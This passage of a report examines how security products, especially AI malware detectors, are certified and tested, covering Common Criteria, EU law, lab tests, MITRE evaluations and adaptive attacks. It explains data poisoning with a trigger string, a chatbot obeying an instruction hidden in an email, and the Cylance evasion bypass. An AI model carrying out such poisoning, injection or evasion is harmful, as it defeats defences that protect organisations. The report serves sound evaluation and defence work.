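| E1 Scope | The boundary is too wide, too narrow or full of exceptions | The vendor leaves login to the customer's own directory service, which nobody evaluates |
| E2 Profile | The product lacks something the profile demands | A device has no local storage for its logs |
| E3 Claims | The product behaves differently from its security target | The vendor claims twelve encryption options and the evaluator finds nine |
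| E4 Evidence | The records do not support the verdict | A recording shows that an encrypted session closed but not why |
| E5 Cryptography | The vendor cannot account for parts it bought | A chip supplier will not explain how its random number generator works |
| E6 Test coverage | Testing is thin where the product is hard to test | Evaluators have to trigger a failure on a specially modified build |
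| E7 Vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for a determined attack | Researchers defeated a certified PIN-entry device with a paperclip |
| E8 Guidance | The manual does not lead to the tested configuration, or the device does not stay in it | A reboot wipes out a security setting |
| E9 Drift | The product or its settings change after certification | A security patch takes the customer off the certified version |

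Patel traces seven of the nine failures to decisions that vendors make before the evaluation starts, such as copying an old security target to a new product. He attributes the other two, E7 and E9, to the Common Criteria model itself and accepts that good preparation can only lessen them. This is hard to reconcile with his rule that a vendor could have prevented every failure on the list.

Some of these failures delay a certificate, which is mainly the vendor's problem. Others leave the buyer with a valid certificate that means less than it seems to. If the detector's vendor draws the boundary around the laptop program alone, the certificate will not cover the server that can make every laptop ignore a folder. An intruder who took over the server could switch off the protection without touching anything the laboratory had tested. The security target would disclose this boundary, but Patel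 thinks buyers rarely open it.

Patel states the study's limits. His experience comes from one laboratory under one national scheme, some years ago, and he knows cryptographic testing much better than vulnerability analysis. He does not say how often any of the failures occurs. The classes are useful as a list of things to check, but a buyer cannot use them to estimate how much to trust a certificate.

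### Vulnerabilities found in certified products

In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) collected the large sample needed to measure frequency. Their software downloaded the public documents for every Common Criteria certificate on the official portal, then compared each product's name and version with the National Vulnerability Database, an American catalogue of publicly known software flaws.

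Of 1,631 active certificates, 88 (5.4%) belonged to products with at least one known vulnerability, as did 274 (7.4%) of 3,725 archived certificates. The 362 products had 3,114 vulnerabilities, about 59% of which became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, which looks worse, but some vendors may have patched the flaws without changing the version number that the software used for matching.

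The counts are rough. When the researchers hand-checked a sample of 100 certificates, 89% of the matches were correct. The true number of vulnerabilities is probably higher, because many flaws never reach the database. Smartcard makers, for example, hardly use it, and the researchers found only two distinct flaws in that category. On the other hand, the software counted every flaw in a product, including those in parts the vendor had left out of the evaluation. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that users expect a certificate to cover the whole product. They mention a network camera that was certified on the assumption that attackers could never connect a device to the local network.

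They also tested whether products that were evaluated more strictly had fewer flaws. They used rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (one quantity always falls as the other rises) to +1 (both always rise together). They excluded smartcards because these were too poorly recorded.

| Measure of strictness | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with their average severity |
|---|---|---|
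| Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Level of vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |

Products with stricter evaluations had about as many known vulnerabilities as others, but less severe ones. Stricter evaluations may help evaluators catch the worst mistakes, or vendors may seek them mainly for small, simple products, which would have had fewer severe flaws anyway. The study has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it cannot show how many flaws certification prevented.

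The most common weaknesses were buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), poor checking of input, and leaks of sensitive information. Janovsky and colleagues found a pattern similar to that in open-source software. Such flaws are particularly dangerous in a malware detector because it routinely opens hostile files. A buffer overflow in the part that reads PDF files could let an attacker take over a laptop by sending an email attachment. But when a detector misclassifies a malicious file as harmless, the mistake rarely gets an entry in a vulnerability database, so figures like these don't measure how often it happens.

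### What European law requires

The EU's version of Common Criteria, EUCC, has been open for certification since February 2025. It is voluntary and has two assurance levels. "Substantial" corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and "high" to AVA_VAN.3 to AVA_VAN.5. The six-week attack on the detector, at 14 points, would therefore not rule out a "substantial" certificate, or even a "high" one if the vendor had chosen AVA_VAN.3.

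The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is compulsory and covers most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Manufacturers must meet its essential requirements and show that they have done so before they attach the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU product law. How they show it depends on the type of product.

| Product | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds, removes or quarantines malware | Important, class I | The manufacturer, if it applies a recognised standard or scheme; otherwise an outside body |
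| Security information and event management (SIEM), which collects and analyses logs | Important, class I | As above |
| Biometric readers | Important, class I | As above |
| Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems | Important, class II | Always an outside body |
| Products in no listed category | Default | The manufacturer |

A manufacturer that assesses its own product writes the technical documentation, tests the product and declares on its own responsibility that it conforms. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the manufacturer of a class I product may do this only if it applies a relevant harmonised standard (one the EU has officially recognised for the purpose), a common specification issued by the Commission, or an EU certification scheme. Until a suitable standard exists for malware detectors, their makers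 will generally need outside assessment.

Outside assessment can take several forms. In a type examination, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government, studies the product's design documents and samples of the product. The manufacturer then declares that the copies it sells match the examined type. Under full quality assurance, the notified body instead approves and audits the manufacturer's system for designing, producing and maintaining its products. Springlex's *Article 32 Conformity assessment procedures for products with digital elements* (2024), an unofficial copy of the article, also lists European certification schemes, where available, and EUCC could be one of these.

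The classes depend on a product's core function. A recital, also in Springlex's copy, explains that a product does not need compulsory outside assessment just because it contains a firewall or an intrusion detection system. A laptop security suite whose main job is finding malware would presumably stay in class I even if it also blocked suspicious network traffic. The lists name neither airport screening software nor prompt injection filters, so makers of these may often be able to assess their own products. To settle borderline cases, the Commission has issued technical descriptions of the categories, which took effect on 21 December 2025 according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories*. Most of the act's duties do not apply until 11 December 2027, according to Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a compliance guide updated in 2026.

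The essential requirements are sensible for the detector. The vendor must sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, protect it from unauthorised access and tampering, minimise its exposed interfaces, supply security updates, and state the detector's intended purpose. None of the requirements sets a minimum detection rate or obliges the vendor to publish the rate the detector achieves.

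The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring such a figure, but it largely leaves these products out. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. According to Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. So the detector does not become high-risk just because an electricity company installs it in its control room.

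Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use and, where appropriate, protect the system against poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses listed alongside it. Vendors of AI security products that fall outside the high-risk categories will not have to meet them.

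The exclusion covers tools that are solely for cybersecurity, so it doesn't apply to one that also controls a safety valve. The recital doesn't change the other high-risk categories, so a product that watches for insider threats could still be high-risk if employers used it to evaluate their staff.

### Protecting the model from tampering

Common Criteria and the Cyber Resilience Act apply to software in general, and neither was designed around machine learning. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has tried to fill this gap with EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles range from the design of a system to the disposal of its data. A companion specification, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity.

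It mainly adds protection for the model and its training data. The invented vendor trains its detector partly on files that customers and researchers submit. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker could submit hundreds of harmless programs that all contain the same unusual string of text. If the vendor labels them harmless and trains on them, the model may learn to treat the string as a sign of safety, and the attacker can then add it to real malware. An attacker who gets into the vendor's systems could also alter the finished model directly.

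A Common Criteria test of signed updates does not catch either attack. The vendor would sign the poisoned model in good faith, and every laptop would correctly accept it. EN 304 223 covers the earlier stages, requiring developers to include attacks such as poisoning in their threat assessments, protect their training data and models, record where the data came from and how the model has changed, and test the system's security before release. It also tells developers to check whether a model's outputs would let users who probe it work out how it functions or gain unintended influence over it.

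An assessor can check most of this, such as whether the vendor has a record of where its training files came from. But the standard sets no minimum for how many attacks a detector must catch. The evidence is about the vendor's precautions, much as in DO-178C, so a carefully guarded model may still be poor at detecting attacks.

### Whether the detector detects malware

Suppose that version 7.2 has an EUCC certificate and a CE mark, and that an assessor has confirmed that it conforms to EN 304 223. Suppose also that the vendor has set its threshold so high that no file raises an alarm and the detector catches no malware. It still passes all four tests in its security target, because it rejects altered updates, encrypts its connection, keeps ordinary users out of its settings and logs every change.

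A security target can include requirements about detection. Under NIAP's module for intrusion prevention systems, evaluators must send the product certain classic network attacks, such as a packet whose sender and recipient addresses are identical, and the product has to recognise them. This works because each attack has a fixed pattern that NIAP could write down.

Patel argues that the precision of the whole approach depends on requirements that list encryption methods or software versions, which the evaluator checks one at a time. A machine-learning component doesn't behave according to a list, and people discover its typical failures instead of specifying them in advance. He thinks nobody yet knows what to require of a classifier or how a laboratory should test for it.

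Buyers want the requirement "The product shall detect malware", but no laboratory can check it against all the malware that exists or will exist. "The product shall detect these 10,000 files" is easy to check, but a vendor could pass by making the detector recognise only those files. A laboratory could also check a detection rate, such as at least 98% of a random sample of recent malware with no more than 0.1% false alarms. This is the most promising of the three requirements, but it fits badly with vulnerability analysis.

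Common Criteria counts an attack as successful if it defeats one of the requirements in the security target. Suppose a moderately skilled evaluator takes a file that the detector catches and spends an afternoon rewriting it until it gets through. This attack scores 3 points for expertise and 0 for time, knowledge, access and equipment. If the detector is required to catch all malware, the attack makes it fail at every level, and probably no detector on the market could pass. If it is required to catch 98%, one rewritten file doesn't violate the requirement, and the evaluators can disregard the method that real attackers are most likely to use. They also can't count the possible rewrites the way they counted the PINs.

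The Cyber Resilience Act raises the same difficulty. It requires products to be sold without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and it defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. If this includes every known way of disguising malware, few vendors of malware detectors could truthfully claim to meet the requirement. If it covers only conventional flaws, such as buffer overflows, a vendor can meet the requirement while knowing how to get malware past its product.

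## Testing how well the product detects attacks

A laboratory can check whether a product meets a required detection rate, such as 98% of recent malware, but the result depends on which attacks the laboratory uses. Nobody has a list of all attacks from which to draw a random sample, so someone has to choose the test attacks. Commercial laboratories do this for malware detectors, and the research organisation MITRE does it for tools that watch company networks. Governments choose the explosives for testing airport scanners, and specialist laboratories make the fake faces and fingers for testing biometric products. The tests also differ in frequency, in what a pass means and in how much vendors know beforehand.

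### Anti-malware laboratories

The best-known laboratories for testing malware detectors are AV-TEST in Germany, AV-Comparatives in Austria and SE Labs in Britain. Each designs its own tests, runs the same attacks against many products, publishes the scores and repeats the process with new attacks a few weeks or months later. In July and August 2026 AV-TEST examined 30 products under Windows 11, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Virenschutz unter Windows 11 für Privatanwender & Unternehmen (Juli/August 2026)* (2026).

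AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026*, a typical detection test, evaluated 16 business products in two ways. Over two months, the laboratory exposed each product to 200 attacks from the internet, such as malicious web addresses. In March, it copied 1,000 recent malicious files onto each machine and ran every file that the product had not flagged on arrival. It counted a file as missed unless the product prevented or reversed every change the malware tried to make.

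Running the files matters because many detectors judge a program partly by its behaviour. Virus Bulletin (2024), another laboratory, tests only the part of a product that examines files without running them, so its VB100 certificate is evidence only about that part.

These are the results for seven of the 16 products:

| Product | Internet attacks blocked, of 200 | False alarms in that test | Malicious files stopped, of 1,000 | False alarms on non-business software |
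|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 200 | 2 | 995 | 0–5 |
| Elastic | 200 | 6 | 1,000 | 31–65 |
| Microsoft | 198 | 0 | 993 | 0–5 |
| CrowdStrike | 197 | 2 | 997 | 16–30 |
| K7 | 197 | 3 | 960 | 16–30 |
| ManageEngine | 196 | 16 | 996 | 31–65 |
| SenseOn | 191 | 1 | 982 | 6–15 |

Elastic was the only product to stop everything, but it also raised many false alarms on unusual software. Its vendor set the malware threshold to "aggressive" for the test, and CrowdStrike chose "Extra Aggressive". AV-Comparatives lets vendors configure their own business products but makes them keep the same settings all year, so they can't choose maximum protection for one test and maximum speed for another. Some of the products arrive with every protection feature switched off, so customers who keep the default settings get no protection.

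Small differences in the table mean little. Bitdefender and CrowdStrike disagreed on three of the 200 internet attacks, and CrowdStrike missed all three. If the products were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the chance that the same product would lose all three is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 0.25$$

A gap of this size could easily be luck. Bitdefender did better than SenseOn in all nine cases where their results differed. The same calculation gives about 0.4% for that result, so chance is a much less likely explanation. The result is a little surprising because SenseOn uses Bitdefender's detection engine alongside its own features, as do Cisco, G Data and VIPRE.

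AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reports that Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Elastic had the best score, 99.8%, after four months and 400 internet attacks. Fifteen of the 16 products earned the laboratory's "Approved" award. The pass mark was 90% in both tests, so a product could miss 100 of the 1,000 files and 40 of the 400 internet attacks and still pass. Sophos is the only product missing from the list of winners. It had scored 98% against internet attacks in March and April, so it probably failed another requirement, such as speed, false alarms or unfixed bugs.

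AV-Comparatives' factsheet gives the number of false alarms but not the number of clean files and websites tested, so a buyer cannot calculate a false alarm rate and use it to estimate the daily workload. AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026) explains that a detection score of 100% only means that a product blocked all the widespread samples in that test.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testers, publishes a code of conduct for both. Under its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) and the successor, version 1.3, a laboratory announces a test, publishes its plan and lets vendors comment. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) is one such plan. Vendors therefore know the type of attack in advance but not the particular files.

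AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) describes a test that mixed targeted attacks with threats then active on the internet. Two vendors became formal "participants", which gave them guaranteed rights in return for signed assurances, and 20 did not. AMTSO confirmed that the test complied with its standard. This is evidence that SE Labs treated vendors fairly, but it doesn't show that the attacks resembled those any particular customer will face.

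### Replaying known attackers

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE's staff repeat the documented methods of a real group of attackers step by step on a test network. For each step, they record whether the product detected it and how informative the alert was. The results therefore also cover what a product detects after an intruder has got in, when a security team may still have time to limit the damage.

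IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* calls MITRE's evaluation an open-book test. MITRE names the attackers months ahead, the techniques are in its public catalogue, and vendors configure their products for the scenario. Vendors may even change settings during the test, and MITRE only marks the detections that followed a change. Such a detection shows that a vendor can adjust its product to catch an attack the vendor already knows about. A customer benefits only if someone makes the same adjustment on the customer's network before the attack.

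MITRE does not score or rank products. It publishes raw counts, which vendors turn into percentages for their advertisements. In the 2021 round, one step could produce several detections, so a product could have more detections than steps and a "detection rate" above 100%. According to a Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek, a vendor that claims 100% is probably showing selected results, using unrealistic settings or treating a learning exercise as a competition. MITRE has also changed its measures several times, so buyers can't compare a product's results from different years.

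William Booth, who runs MITRE's evaluations, said some vendors in the 2024 round had higher false alarm rates than detection rates, according to MITRE's summary of his interview with CyberScoop. For the 2025 round, MITRE gave more weight to precise alerts that help a security team decide what to do.

That round, with results published in December 2025, is the latest for enterprise products. MITRE's staff imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that often tricks help desk staff into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. Only 11 vendors took part, including CrowdStrike, ESET, Sophos and Trend Micro. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports 19 participants in 2024 and 30 in 2023, but Techzine reports 29 in 2023 and 30 in 2022.

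Microsoft withdrew in June 2025. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed on 12 September that they would not take part either, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) reported. All three gave similar reasons:

- Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on new products and its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme.
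- SentinelOne (2025) said it was giving priority to work on its products.
- Palo Alto Networks said it was changing the focus of its engineering and testing resources.

This explanation is plausible, because preparing for an open-book test takes a lot of engineers' time. The vendors may also have wanted to avoid a worse result. Palo Alto Networks had advertised 100% detection in each of the two previous rounds, so another round could hardly improve its record and might spoil it. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Poireault's magazine that his team tries to make the test harder every year and sometimes doesn't "get the balance quite right". A voluntary test depends on vendors' willingness to risk a bad result, and when a product is missing, buyers can't tell whether it would have done badly.

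MITRE has since promised more dialogue with vendors. Its 2026 evaluations are under way, and Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, has announced that it is taking part. SE Labs has started a rival programme called PIVOT, in which its staff imitate known attackers from the first break-in onwards. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have joined. Poireault reports that testing began in July 2026 and that SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

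### Explosives detection at airports

Airports may only buy approved scanners, so vendors can't skip the test. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, the US Congress required the government to certify explosives detection equipment before making airlines use it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) now sets the standard, and a government laboratory in New Jersey tests the machines with real explosives hidden in bags.

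The standard specifies which explosives a machine must detect and in what quantities, and sets a minimum detection rate, a maximum false alarm rate and a minimum number of bags per hour. The figures are classified. Manufacturers' staff with security clearance can see what their machine has to detect, because they need this information to design it, but they do not know what the testers will put in each bag.

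The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of 44 states, has run its Common Evaluation Process for screening equipment since 2008. Government-approved test centres in several countries follow the same confidential methods, so a manufacturer doesn't need a separate test in every country. ECAC publishes a list of the machines that met each standard and gives the detailed results only to national authorities. The EU likewise publishes its general rules on screening equipment but keeps the detection requirements in an unpublished decision.

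Governments raise these standards when they learn of new kinds of bomb. In 2006 British police uncovered a plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives in drinks bottles, and liquid-detection equipment was among the first types that ECAC's process covered. In 2009 a passenger tried to set off a bomb sewn into his underwear. A metal detector could not find the bomb, and airports then installed many more body scanners.

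A stricter standard doesn't improve the machines that airports already have. The TSA tightened its requirements for checked baggage in 2005 and again in 2010. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that some certified machines in service were still set to detect explosives only at 1998 levels, two standards out of date. The TSA had also struggled to collect the data on new explosives that manufacturers needed to improve their detection software.

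The public sees little of this process. Some European airports had installed new cabin baggage scanners and stopped enforcing the 100-millilitre limit on liquids. In September 2024 the European Commission restored the limit at these airports, citing a temporary technical issue, but did not publish what the scanners had failed to detect. In July 2025 one manufacturer's updated scanner was approved for larger bottles, and airports that used it could drop the limit again.

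Certification measures only the machine's performance. Authorities assess screening officers separately, for example by inserting fictional threats into X-ray images or sending testers with hidden weapons through checkpoints.

### Fake faces and fingers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing biometric spoof detection. It calls a fake a presentation attack instrument. Fakes made in the same way, such as all photographs printed on matt paper, belong to one species. The main measure is the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which testers calculate for each species separately:

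$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attempts with this species that the product took for a real person}}{\text{all attempts with this species}}$$

This is the miss rate for one kind of attack. A second measure, the false alarm rate, is the share of real people the product mistakes for fakes.

Suppose testers try six species 150 times each. The product stops all the printed photographs, phone screens and other simple fakes, but 30 of the 150 attempts with a paper mask succeed. The overall miss rate is 30 out of 900, or 3.3%, while the APCER for the paper mask is 20%. An attacker who knows about the mask will use only that, so 20% is the figure that matters. The standard doesn't let testers report only the average, which would hide this weakness.

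Anti-malware scores average over the whole sample. A detector that stops 99% of 1,000 files might miss ten unrelated files or all ten files from one family. The second result is worse, because the criminals behind that family can get past the detector every time. Reporting each family's miss rate would show the difference, although malware families are harder to define than masks and may contain only a few files each.

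The ISO standard sets no pass mark or levels of difficulty, but laboratories and industry groups have added their own. iBeta, an American laboratory whose letters of confirmation many vendors publish, grades its tests by how much effort the fakes take to make. At level 1, its testers use fakes that an unskilled person could make within a day from household materials for about $30 each. At level 2, they have a few days and up to about $300, enough for a 3D-printed or latex mask. Level 3 involves still more elaborate fakes. This grading resembles the attack potential score in Common Criteria. The level matters to a buyer as much as the pass, since a bank that expects organised fraud would learn little from a level 1 result.

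Even if a product stops all 150 attempts with one species, the $3/n$ rule only gives an upper bound of 2% on its miss rate for that species, provided that the attempts are independent. Testers often repeat the same few masks on the same few people, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result gives no bound for species that the laboratory did not make.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only fakes held up to the sensor. A fraudster can instead feed a computer-generated video directly into a banking app, as if it came from the phone's camera. In 2024 the European standards body CEN published a separate specification for testing against such injection attacks. A product that has passed only the ISO test may have no defence against them.

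### Public tests and secret tests

The table compares the four regimes.

| Regime | Who sets the tests | What vendors know beforehand | How often | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-malware laboratories | Each laboratory | The method, but not the samples | Several times a year | A score above the laboratory's mark on recent, mostly widespread malware |
| ATT&CK Evaluations | MITRE | The attackers and their techniques | About once a year | There is no pass; MITRE publishes what each product detected |
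| Explosives detection | Governments | The requirements, under security clearance | Once per configuration, and again when standards rise | The machine met a confidential minimum |
| Biometric spoof detection | ISO for the method, laboratories or industry groups for levels and pass marks | The method and the general types of fake | When the vendor orders a test | The product resisted the species tried at that level |

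Publishing a test lets buyers compare products and outsiders find mistakes in the method, but it also lets vendors train for the test. For example, if a detector misses 30 of 1,000 files and the laboratory gives those 30 to the vendor to check the result, the vendor can add a fingerprint for each overnight and score 100% on a repeat of the test.

Anti-malware laboratories collect new samples for every test, partly because old ones lose their value. But vendors still learn what sort of malware a laboratory tends to collect. If it mostly collects files that are spreading widely, a vendor can raise its score by working on those and neglecting the rare, targeted attacks that may do a company far more harm. This can happen without cheating, because engineers naturally fix the weaknesses that appear in reviews.

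Keeping tests secret makes it harder for vendors to train their products to pass them, and it also keeps useful information from attackers. If a government announced that scanners must detect at least, say, 300 grams of a certain explosive, a bomber would know to carry 250. Publishing malware tests is less risky, because criminals can already buy the products and try their files against them.

Keeping the results secret means that buyers can't check them. An airport may know that two scanners both met the standard but not which detects more, or whether either barely passed. Independent researchers can't tell whether the test bags resemble real luggage. This arrangement works well enough in aviation because the national authorities that receive the results are also accountable for airport security. Schools and shopping centres have no such authority acting for them.

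Some test reports don't name the products that failed. In its Endpoint Prevention and Response Test, AV-Comparatives ran 50 multi-stage attacks against 14 products, and 11 reached the combined pass mark of 92%. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) names those 11 but not the three that failed. A buyer whose product isn't on the list can't tell whether it failed or never entered. Anonymity may persuade nervous vendors to take part, but it hides the results that would help buyers most.

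SE Labs is trying another approach with PIVOT. Analysts at Gartner and Forrester, two firms that advise companies on buying technology, will examine its evidence before publication. This gives buyers a second opinion without releasing every detail of the attacks. But both firms also sell services to technology vendors, so they are not fully independent.

### New schemes for AI

None of these four regimes was designed for prompt injection filters or for response agents that act on a company's network. Two organisations launched AI schemes in 2026 that a buyer might expect to cover these products.

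Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three assessments that the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced in October. The most relevant one measures the performance of applications that run on large language models. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's data, prompts and safeguards, which is sensible because the same model can behave differently in two applications. BSI can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts and relevant, whether the application produces toxic text, and how well it summarises.

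The published list of measures covers quality in ordinary use. It doesn't include the share of prompt injection attacks that the application stops. A chatbot could answer every test question correctly and still obey an instruction hidden in an email. A buyer who cares about such attacks would have to ask BSI whether its testers tried any, how they chose them and how many succeeded.

BSI's other two assessments have less to do with detection. One examines how a developer identifies and controls the risks of a particular AI product, and developers that pass receive a certificate. The other prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems for the EU AI Act. It covers uses such as identifying people at a distance but excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as the face check that unlocks a phone or a bank account. BSI is running this assessment as a pilot and cannot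 yet issue the formal certificate that the act requires, because it is still seeking designation as a notified body.

CREST, an international non-profit that accredits providers of security services, has new requirements for the use of AI in penetration testing, where a customer pays specialists to break into its systems and report the weaknesses. According to Sama News, CREST's own research found that three-quarters of providers had used AI in the previous year. To earn the additional accreditation, a provider must show that it governs its AI tools properly, uses them safely and is open about doing so. CREST can enforce the requirements through its complaints and disciplinary procedures, which gives them more force than a voluntary pledge.

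This accreditation applies to the service provider. It may reassure customers that an AI agent won't damage their systems or leak their data during a test, but it doesn't measure how many weaknesses the agent finds. A vendor could also have an accredited firm attack its detector, but the value of that test would depend on which attacks the firm tried and how long it had, and the accreditation doesn't set either.

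### When marketing outruns the evidence

Evolv Technologies, a company in Massachusetts, sold AI-powered weapons scanners to schools, stadiums and hospitals. No federal rule required a certificate for such scanners, so buyers depended heavily on what the company told them. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of making false claims. By then its Express scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 states.

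According to the FTC's complaint, Evolv claimed that its Express scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed weapons in several schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, quoted the complaint's argument that calling Express a "weapons detection" system was only a marketing distinction, because the scanners detect nothing but metal.

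In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, which in a school with 1,000 students would mean stopping about 500 of them every morning. In 2023 Evolv introduced a new setting to catch more knives but warned that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and possibly require extra staff. Evolv had advertised both good detection and short queues, but schools had to choose between them.

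Better evidence existed before the FTC acted. In 2022 the BBC reported that the scanners had missed large knives in 42% of 24 attempts in a test by an American research centre for sports venue security. The public version of the centre's report omitted this result and gave the system a high overall score. The company also boasted of government approvals, but Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reported that it had lied about them. Knowing that the scanner had been tested would have been of little use to a school without the miss rate for knives.

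The proposed settlement let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It also barred Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, their false alarm rates or the results of any testing. The FTC's summary of the terms mentions no minimum detection rate, so Evolv could keep selling a scanner that misses knives as long as it doesn't mislead buyers about how well the scanner works.

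## Attackers who adapt to the certified product

When a laboratory runs 1,000 malicious files through a detector, the result is a fair guide to the next 1,000 files if no opponent selects the failures, as the second premise of the aviation argument assumes. But an attacker who owns a copy of the detector can keep changing one file until it gets through, and then use only that file. Even an accurate laboratory result can therefore be of little use to a buyer who wants to know how well the detector will work against such an attacker.

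### Describing the attacker

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the designers have completely specified the defence. The attacker can use everything they know about the defence and is limited only by the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do.

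| | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows only that the victim has some kind of detector | Knows the design, and perhaps the model's weights |
| Access | Meets the product only on the victim's machines | Owns a private copy |
| Attempts | A few, before someone notices | As many as the computing budget allows |
| Feedback | Learns at most whether the attack worked | Sees the exact score after every attempt |

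Few attackers are strong in every respect. Anyone who can buy a malware detector can test files against it in private for as long as they like. A fraudster probing a bank's face check may get five attempts before the account locks, and someone who tests an airport scanner with a real weapon risks arrest on the first attempt.

The miss rate that laboratories report is an average-case error, the chance that the detector $f$ passes an attack $x$ drawn from the test collection $D$:

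$$E_{\text{average}} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x) = \text{harmless}\big]$$

An adaptive attacker makes the worst-case error matter more. Let $A(x)$ stand for all the versions of $x$ that still do their damage and that the attacker is able to make and try. Then

$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[f(x') = \text{harmless for at least one } x' \in A(x)\big]$$

Suppose a detector stops 990 of 1,000 malicious files, but a team of testers finds a passing version of 850 of the 1,000. The average-case error is 1%, and the worst-case error is at least 85%, because a better team might have found passing versions of the other 150.

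Testers can also understate the worst case when they combine their results. If one attack method gets half of the files through and another gets the other half through, reporting the best single method gives a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who tries both methods on each file would get every file through. The 2018 study therefore advised researchers to count the best attack on each input.

### Repeated attempts

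If each variant of a file has an independent 0.1% chance of evading the detector, the chance that at least one of 1,000 variants succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. With 3,000 variants it is 95%. A computer that checks one file a second gets through the first 1,000 in 17 minutes.

Real attempts are not independent, because variants of one file resemble each other. If the detector recognises something they all share, the thousandth attempt may have as little chance of success as the first. This dependence helps the defender, but an attacker who gets feedback can use each result to improve the next attempt.

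Suppose a file gets past the detector only if the attacker makes ten yes-or-no choices about its contents correctly. A random guess succeeds once in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ attempts on average, which is again about 0.1%. But if the attacker sees the detector's score, and each correct choice lowers it separately, they can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and succeed in about a dozen attempts. Two attackers can therefore differ roughly a hundredfold in how many attempts they need, even if they face the same detector and a random guess has the same 0.1% chance of success.

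A file that gets past the product at one customer can also get past it at every other customer with the same version and settings, because identical copies classify the same file the same way. If finding such a file costs an attacker $20,000 and 10,000 companies run identical copies, the attacker spends $2 per potential victim.

Combining products may add little protection against attackers who adapt to the combination. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combined defences for image classifiers. Attacks designed against the whole combination defeated it, and it was not much more resilient than its parts. Attacks built for one detector also often worked on others. So if two filters each miss 1% of attacks, buyers can't assume that both will miss only 0.01%, because that figure is right only if the filters fail independently.

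### What happened when researchers adapted

In July 2019 Skylight Cyber, an Australian company, showed that it could get most malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product built around a neural network. Its researchers studied the model and found a simple change that made malicious files look harmless to it but left the malware intact. The change worked on all ten of the most common malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance reported that the bypass worked 50% of the time in its own tests and, according to SC Media, disputed the researchers' description of it as "universal".

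Even the lower rate is bad for a product meant to stop malware. The CERT Coordination Center's public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), said that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. The weakness came from a feature that let certain harmless programs through. Cylance may have added this feature to reduce false alarms.

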